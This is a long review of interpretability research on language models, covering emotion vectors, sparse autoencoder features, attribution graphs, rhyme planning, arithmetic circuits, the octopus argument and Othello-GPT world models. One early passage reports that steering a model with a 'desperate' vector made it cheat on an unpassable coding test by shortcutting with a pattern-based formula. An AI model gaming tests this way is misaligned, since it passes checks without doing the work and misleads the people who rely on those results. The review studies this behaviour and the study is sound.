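- In 16 passages, one person has one emotion and another person has a different one. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, for example as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and became stronger in later ones. "Her" has no emotional content, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.
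- Twelve prompts suggested an emotion without naming it, such as guilt after forgetting a mother's birthday. The matching vectors responded, but phrases like "I feel terrible" left some strong cues in place.

In another pair of prompts, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector was more active over the party description when the marriage was going well. This is weaker evidence than the dose test, because the model could have carried forward the tone of "good" or "hard".

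Steering gave a related result for the model's output. When a coding task had a test that the model couldn't pass honestly, steering with the "desperate" vector made it more likely to cheat. In one example, it was supposed to add up a long list of numbers very quickly. It checked whether the first ten followed a regular pattern and, if so, used a formula for the whole list. The team saw no clear signs of desperation in what the model wrote. If the vector had only promoted desperate-sounding words, those words should have appeared. (The team stresses that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.)

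Labelled examples do not guarantee a good direction, though. The team also trained a classifier to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. On new dialogues like those in its training data, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the team suspects it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Labelled directions, like SAE features, therefore need to be tested on text from other sources.

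### One word with several meanings

Ambiguous words are a direct test of whether SAE features follow meaning or wording, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" can be where astronauts walk or the gap between someone's teeth.

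For each sentence, they recorded which feature was most active on the shared word. If features follow meaning, the two sentences should have the same top feature when the meanings match and different ones when they don't. Always finding the same top feature or always finding different ones would score 50%.

The results for three publicly available SAEs are:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meaning differs | Overall accuracy |
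|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In all three models, the top feature usually stayed the same when the word's meaning changed. Meaning still had a considerable effect on the top feature in GPT-2 Small, but almost none in the other two.

The test uses only the most active feature in each sentence, which may make the SAEs seem worse than they are. A dictionary could have one feature for the word "space" and weaker ones for its different senses, just as Sonnet has separate features for the word "alone" and the wish to be alone. The word feature would then be the most active in both sentences, and the test would miss the others. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may not represent the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

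A change in the top feature can also be misleading. In GPT-2 Small, the top feature for "space" in the astronaut sentence promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", which fits the meaning. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature promotes "oons", "istics" and "park", the endings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". This feature seems to complete the string "ball" and has no obvious connection to dancing. The test still counts this as a success because the feature differs from the one for the ball used in games.

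When the SAE's dictionary was eight times as wide as GPT-2's residual stream, accuracy was 60% in layer 4 and 50% in layer 6. Larger dictionaries raised it to about 67% in both layers, so some of the failure to separate meanings came from dictionaries that were too small.

From about layer 6 onwards, sentences with different meanings also had different top features more often. This agrees with the emotion study, where context had more effect on later layers. But if a dictionary's features were active at random, sentences with different meanings would have different top features almost 100% of the time. This increase is therefore good evidence that features follow meaning only if sentences with the same meaning still share a top feature.

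The emotion vectors followed meaning much better than these SAE features did, but the two studies also used models of different sizes and tested different kinds of concepts. To find out whether the SAE causes this difference, researchers could train one on Sonnet 4.5 and run it on the Tylenol prompts. If no feature changed with the dose as the "terrified" vector does, the model's activations would contain the meaning but the SAE's features would not.

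## Does the model compute with its abstract features?

The model does compute with its abstract features on some prompts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with features for California, the model changed its answer about a state capital from Austin to Sacramento, although the prompt named neither state. But the best evidence covers few prompts, and some features with equally conceptual labels seem to affect only what the model writes.

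### A giraffe feature that the network doesn't need

A dictionary can contain a concept that the network never uses. For example, suppose a network draws whatever animal the user names. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to about fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers using only geometry.

An SAE trained on the later layers, with requests for hundreds of animals, would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each request names one animal and the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over fifty. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. Someone could set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn and get a drawing of one, even if the network had never seen a unicorn in training. The dictionary would therefore identify the animal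 correctly but give a misleading account of how the network draws it.

Ablation alone would not reveal the mistake. Subtracting the giraffe direction changes many of the fifty numbers at once, so the drawing would change whether or not the network used a giraffe feature. A more informative test changes one step of the supposed computation and checks whether the later steps produce the correct results for the new value.

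This problem is probably less common in language models, though it may still occur in particular cases. The drawing network performs one task on every input, while a language model can perform a huge number of tasks and needs only a few for any one text. The attributes that matter for one task are therefore rarely active across all texts, which suits an SAE. The SAE's dictionary also has a limited size and must cover every other task, so learning the attributes may work better than using a thousand features for individual animals.

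### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3 Sonnet using the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", Sonnet has to connect Bryant to a place, the place to a state and the state to its capital. The team estimated how much each feature contributed to Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the capital of New York:

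attribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g is the direction in activation space that most quickly widens the gap between the two cities' logits. Calculating g once gives an estimate for every feature, whereas ablation needs a separate run of the model for each one. The estimate assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to its strength, so the team checked it with ablations.

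The five features with the largest ablation effects also had the largest attributions. They were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers (Bryant's team). Most of the features that were most active on the prompt mattered much less, so someone who looked only at the most active features would have missed several of the steps.

The researchers also asked Sonnet about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects on the answer, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This partly answers the worry that the California feature is active only because Bryant's name and California's often appear together. That association could activate the feature on both prompts, but Sonnet's answer depended on the feature only when the question was about a state.

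These ablations show that each feature affects the output, but not that the Bryant feature activates the California feature or that the California feature leads to "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps those connections for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs for Haiku in six steps:

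1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for all of the model's MLP layers. This gave them a substitute model that is easier to interpret than the original.
2. They ran the prompt and measured where the transcoder's output differed from the real MLP output. They added these differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and held them fixed.
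4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
5. They removed features and connections with little influence on the answer, and grouped the remaining features by hand into "supernodes" with similar meanings and roles.
6. They changed groups of features in the original model to check what the graph predicted.

Holding attention fixed makes the fourth step simple. (The calculation also fixes the rescaling that the model applies between layers.) The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features:

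contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" activates when its input is above 4.5. A Texas feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. A feature for saying a capital contributes 2, and a direct connection from a Dallas feature contributes 1. The total is 6, so the "Austin" feature activates. Without the Texas contribution the total is 3, and without the capital contribution it is 4, so removing either one turns the feature off. Without the direct Dallas connection the total is 5, and the feature stays on. The model would be combining the state with the need to name a capital, while the direct connection from Dallas adds to the input but can't activate the feature alone.

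### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The real graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" looks much like this example. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the changes in its features, because the team's method holds some earlier features at chosen values, which guarantees that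 certain effects on other features will match the graph.

For the swap, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

After the swap, Haiku said "Sacramento", although the words "Dallas" and "capital" were still in the prompt. If it had memorised "Austin" as the continuation of text about Dallas and a capital, as the word-level explanation would have it, it should still have said "Austin". The California features can't simply make the model say "California" either, since it named the capital instead. Later steps must have taken the new state and found its capital. The team also swapped in places that are not US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention.

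This is modest two-step reasoning. Each step could be a memorised fact, one linking Dallas to Texas and the other Texas to Austin. The swap shows that the model can feed the result of the first step into the second, but not how much the direct route contributes on the ordinary prompt.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step processing in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point to a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B. In most of this work, people had to read the graphs and name the groups. *ADAG* automates this by clustering components according to what influences them and what they influence, then having a language model describe each cluster. This makes it practical to study many questions about capitals instead of a single example.

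### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku could also choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The team had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

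The team then suppressed those features and injected a "green" feature from another poem at each position in the prompt in turn. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. One line became "And all the world is wet and green."

The model put "green" at the end of the line, after other words that led up to it. A feature that only made "green" more likely as the next word would have put it at the start. The graph for the word "like" in the original couplet shows how a feature can influence the earlier words in a line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that suited "habit". One of the successful "rabbit" lines in the team's table ends with "a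 timid hare", which would be strange if the feature carried only the word "rabbit".

The planned-word features are not very abstract by the standards of earlier sections. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. So a feature can be closely tied to a particular word and still be part of a computation that goes well beyond choosing the next word.

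### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Four 2026 studies of open models agree less than their titles suggest. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two effects that a plan should have. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the future word.

In a simple test of planning, models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected word, "accountant", requires "an" before it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely.

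This has a word-level explanation too. The direction for "accountant" might happen to overlap with the direction that promotes "an", so the model would need no plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while freezing all the others. Freezing them made the effects much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including ones for saying "a" or "an".

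On couplets, the models showed forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen3 models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model ordinarily rhymes about 60% of the time. But the new second line did no more to prepare for the new rhyme than the original one did. The models mostly seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only when they were near the end of the second. In a few cases, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active early enough to set up a short phrase like "in the night".

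In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal among them. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line. In every model, adding it at the line's last word changed the rhyme of the second line.

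That result alone is compatible with improvisation, because the intervention may only change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A second test gives better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete what was left. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words do prepare for the rhyme, although the last few words before it could account for the result.

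*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) most clearly separates information that a model contains from information that it uses. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, which worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. Although the rhyme is available at the line break in those two models, they apparently take it from the previous line's last word.

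Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information in their own way. When they replaced only the information these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran tests at the line break in four small models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't reliably change the rhyme. We would expect this behaviour from a feature that only promotes the next word, but the Haiku result rules out this behaviour in Haiku.

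Jacopin's features might have been the wrong ones, since they came from a search for directions that promote rhyming words. So Jacopin also replaced the model's entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. That poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation.

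Size alone doesn't explain which models store a usable plan at the line break. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, while Ma and Rui found almost none in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Across studies, the smallest models plan least, but something about how Google trained or designed the Gemma models probably matters too.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. The approximate path uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is around 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

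When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the original answer shows no such procedure, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

The same last-digit feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, which is evidence against the simplest alternative, that Haiku has memorised "36 + 59 = 95". One is a table of astronomical observations, in which a period starts at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. Another is an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering implies that the year before its first volume was 1959, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Haiku predicts 1995, although the reference doesn't mention 1959.

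To test whether Haiku had memorised the reference, Lindsey and colleagues replaced its feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the correct last digit for the new sum, 18. Memorisation would not explain that change, so the model must have been using the feature as part of a calculation.

Haiku can also use a sum without stating it. In `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". Other features respond to the further step in the expression, and the same addition features then help produce 27. The addition features' role depends on the rest of the problem, which would be hard to see from a list of the tokens they promote.

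### Are many narrow rules shallow?

Before the Haiku study, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent algorithm. In their account, individual neurons respond to particular patterns in the numbers, such as a value within a certain range, and make the answers that fit more likely. Many such neurons together produce the correct answer. If so, one could say that the model doesn't really add and only has a large collection of tricks.

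Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that a mechanism must be unreliable because it contains a rule that would be unreliable by itself. When Haiku adds two numbers, each path supplies information that the other lacks, so neither can give the answer alone but the two together can.

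The number of rules needed supports the view that the model computes sums rather than recalling each one. There are 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so a memorised table would need 10,000 entries. The last-digit path needs at most 100 rules, one for each pair of final digits, and each rule covers 100 problems. The estimate of the sum only has to be within 5 of the true answer to pick out the right number with that last digit. Few would call it shallow when people add larger numbers using memorised single-digit sums.

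The count assumes that the rules are reliable on every problem they are needed for. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics in Llama 3 work only over restricted ranges of numbers, so a collection of such rules might not cover every case. A better test of depth is therefore how many cases the combined rules cover, including unfamiliar ones, and whether the same mechanism works when the problem is presented differently.

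Later work on a similar model suggests more abstract computation than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP layer to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To answer "What month is eight months after June?", the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

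Those neurons also combine several incomplete answers. They represent a number by its position on circles of different sizes, a bit like the hands of a clock. On a circle with 5 positions, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with 20 positions separates them. Each circle is ambiguous by itself, as Haiku's last-digit path is, but the combination works for many kinds of addition.

Some collections of narrow rules are shallow. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training data linked certain actors' names with good or bad reviews, and the model used the names, so swapping one name for another often reversed its classification. The rule had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion, and no other path in the model corrected it. Narrow rules are shallow when the model uses them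 instead of doing the task, as it did here, and much less so when each rule does part of the task.

### What the graphs leave out

The three Haiku cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method works well. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The cases show that Haiku can work this way, but not how often it does.

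Even a successful graph directly describes only the substitute model. Error nodes make the substitute's output match the original's on one prompt, but the graph doesn't explain what happens inside those nodes. The substitute might also contain a chain of several steps that doesn't exist in the original. That makes the swaps especially important, since they take place in Haiku itself.

The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to one position rather than another. On the prompts about the opposite of "small", the features for opposites affected the features for largeness partly by changing where the model attended, and the graph did not show that link.

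Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical strength for the intervention in the rhyme experiment, and Jacopin found that the choice of strength or feature can change an intervention's apparent result. In one small Qwen3 model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability by a factor of 3.5, while injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised it by a factor of 33,860. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only about 0.9%, so the model would still rarely have written the word.

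### Features that mainly control the output

Some features have conceptual labels but seem to control only what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a French feature in Gemma 3. Ablating it stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood French and did as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

The comprehension test shows that ablating this feature leaves the model's knowledge of French intact, although the ablated model's writing alone might suggest otherwise. The feature is therefore not the model's concept of French, despite what the texts that activate it might suggest. The paper concludes that interventions of this kind change the text a model tends to produce but not its knowledge.

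A single ablation can't show that the feature has no role in comprehension, because other features may compensate for its loss. Still, the result is consistent with Haiku's separate features for an answer's meaning and its language. It also suggests a control that many ablation and steering studies lack. If a feature represents a concept that the model reasons with, ablating it should affect answers to questions about the concept as well as sentences that mention it.

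Liu and Deng look for output features without running any text through the model. They multiply each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and check whether the tokens it most promotes form a coherent group. On average across layers, about 24% of features passed this test in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The exact shares depend on the cut-off, but the pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng moved it.

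In both Gemma models, the share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. When Liu and Deng instead checked which input tokens each feature recognises, the share in Llama was very high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the model.

Together, the two Llama trends mean that fewer features in the middle layers are clearly tied to particular input or output words. Features in these layers also have the most influence on the next layer's attention. A feature for Texas could be useful here because later layers could use it before the model has to choose a word. But a feature that fails both token tests could instead be a poorly learned mixture with no clear role. Liu and Deng's method can narrow the search for features that the model computes with, but confirming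 one still requires an intervention like the Dallas swap.

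## Is predicting the next word opposed to understanding?

Predicting the next word is compatible with understanding. Prediction is the task a language model is trained on, and any understanding it has depends on how it does that task. A model could predict well by memorising phrases, by keeping track of the situation a text describes, or both. The main counterargument is that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone.

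Predicting the next word can require more than word patterns. Suppose a detective story ends with "Only one person could have locked the study, and that was", followed by a name, and the names of the four suspects have appeared equally often. In training, a model's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right word. A model that relies only on which names are in the story gives each a probability of 25%, for a penalty of 2 bits. A model that has kept track of who had the key could give the right name 95%, for a penalty of 0.07 bits. Because training adjusts the model to lower this penalty, it favors following the plot.

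The reward is small, though, because it comes only once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and a simpler rule, such as picking the least likely suspect, would earn part of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a more general limit in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if the difference improves its predictions, but it won't learn a distinction that never does. The prediction task alone doesn't determine what a model learns, so researchers have to look inside the model or test it on something new.

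### One task, two mechanisms

An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, is the clearest case of one task with two mechanisms. Nanda's team trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The model first memorised the answers, so it soon got every training problem right but most new problems wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new problems rose to nearly 100%.

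By then the model had learned a general method. It treats each number as an angle, with 113 steps to a full turn, and adds the angles using standard identities such as:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The model then scores each possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. If the correct answer were 13, a single circle would give 12 and 14 almost the same score (0.998 times that of 13), so the model combines five circles that turn at different speeds, much as Llama 3.1 8B combines circles for ordinary sums.

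The task was the same throughout, so we can't infer from it which mechanism the model was using. Training also penalized large weights, and the model moved to the general method only when that penalty was present. The result shows that having one layer doesn't limit a model to word associations, but this was a toy model with a single, very regular task, and the rule for adding numbers is far simpler than the rules behind ordinary text.

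### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains the expression-intent pairs that go together. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it gives the model no signal for learning which expressions go with which intents.

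In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful only because A assumes that a person wrote it and meant something by it. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it can't connect the words to bears and sticks.

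Bender and Koller make the same point about computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program does when it runs, and then has to give a program's output. They agree that this test is unfair because someone who knows what Java means can run a program, and the training data doesn't show what running one involves.

The argument is strongest when combined with evidence that models succeed by using shortcuts. Bender and Koller cite a study in which BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added examples so that certain words no longer gave away the answers. Beckmann and Queloz list *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, among the sources for the related view that language models only match patterns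 of words. On this view, models do well by using shortcuts, and their text seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning.

### Replies about reference and use

Bender and Koller also predicted, wrongly, that no model trained purely on text could do sums like three plus five. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. Llama 3.1 8B, which learned mainly by predicting text, adds much larger numbers.

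Their main argument, which doesn't depend on that prediction, is hard to test by measuring performance. They accept that they would seem to be wrong if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages could translate accurately between them, but they say this might instead mean that translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, the dispute is more about how to define meaning than about what models can do.

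One reply to the definition is that people can refer to Aristotle and to quarks even though they know both only from what others have written or said. Perhaps the octopus's word "coconut" likewise refers to coconuts because A's and B's did. Bender and Koller could answer that people add such words to a vocabulary that experience has already tied to the world. They cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Measuring a model's features won't settle this dispute, because it depends on what makes a word refer to a thing.

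Another reply is that real training data contains more than form. Bender and Koller concede that unit tests in GitHub code, which specify what a program should output for a given input, offer partial grounding, but they add that the learner would need some way to recognise them as tests. They also allow that photographs paired with text could teach some meaning. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, as do most leading models in 2026, so the strict form of the argument applies to few of them.

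A third reply starts from the idea that meaning depends on use. According to functional role theories, a concept gets its content from its role in a system. For example, someone who has the concept of a bachelor connects it to being unmarried. Bender and Koller reject the idea that a word's use is just its distribution in text, but functional role theories concern connections between internal states, which researchers can look for. Beckmann and Queloz argue that MLP layers make such connections, for instance by adding features for "mammal" and "furriness" when a feature for "cat" is active.

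A representation should also be capable of being wrong. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Mollo and Millière argue that training makes this possible because it selects internal states for their effects, which gives them a function they can fail to perform. This is plausible for states the model relies on, but less clear for a direction in an SAE's dictionary. The model's training selected its weights, not the dictionary, which can contain a "giraffe" feature that the model never uses.

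### A board the model never saw

Bender and Koller wrote that neural networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but called similarity a weak reflection of meaning. A model later trained on the board game Othello learned something more structured than similarity from sequences alone.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

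In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 25 million parameters, on lists of moves from Othello games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, but the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

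They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, while linear probes were wrong 21% to 24% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe may have worked out the board itself, rather than the model, since such a probe can do a lot of computation.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this worry. The earlier probes had classified discs as black or white. Simple linear probes that instead classified them as the current player's or the opponent's could read the board almost perfectly. Both teams also edited the board in the model's activations. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it must use this internal board to predict moves.

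A probe can still score well on squares that are easy to guess, since a square that nobody has played on is probably empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with predictions made without working out any colour changes, for example from who played each square and how long ago. It concludes that the case for a board representation is strongest when probes code the discs by player rather than by colour.

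In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They trained all seven on Othello moves, so their result is weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

These results count against the claim that a model trained on form can represent only form. They don't show that Othello-GPT's tokens refer to squares on a real board. The researchers know the convention that matches each token to a square, but the model never receives it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this convention separately, as one of several "bridge principles".

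### Many local rules

A model can represent the board correctly without one general rule for updating it. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses many narrow rules. One updates certain squares only when someone plays on A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and make edge moves more likely near the end. The model may also have a compact general method, but nobody has found one.

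The rules cover the game well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions. As with Haiku's addition, how narrow each rule is matters less than how much the rules cover together. They may cover the end of the game less well, since Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found hints that the model uses other circuits to find legal moves there. Beckmann and Queloz interpret this as a switch to shortcuts that take less computation.

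Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models that have learned Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked two things:

- whether the model gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board
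- whether its answers for different boards varied independently

On two scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the Othello training did not help by these measures.

But the labels were random, so the test penalises a model for giving similar boards similar labels, which is usually sensible. Training on Othello helped a great deal when the task depended on the board in a regular way. The trained transformer was 96% accurate at judging which player had more discs, compared with 75% for the one that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues report both results but stress the first. Together, the results suggest that the model has useful information about the board without treating each complete board as a unit.

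The same study found that the models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. One would expect this if a model learns only as much about the board as it needs for its predictions.

### Orbits without Newton

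In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that can predict planets' orbits has learned anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applied to other problems.

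They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The true law is:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One depended only on a single mass, not on distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered the right law every time, so the task was possible.

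The task was also hard for a model trained only on positions. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but positions reveal very little about mass because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a star. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. But they left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and could be predicted without forces.

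Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing the set-up. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for nearby places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and the size and shape of its orbit. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

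| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, a model can't see enough of the curve to fit an ellipse easily. But over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Computing the force is a good way to predict because the force determines the acceleration. With 100 positions, fitting the ellipse works better and is less sensitive to noise. The models given 100 positions looked more like Kepler and made more accurate predictions.

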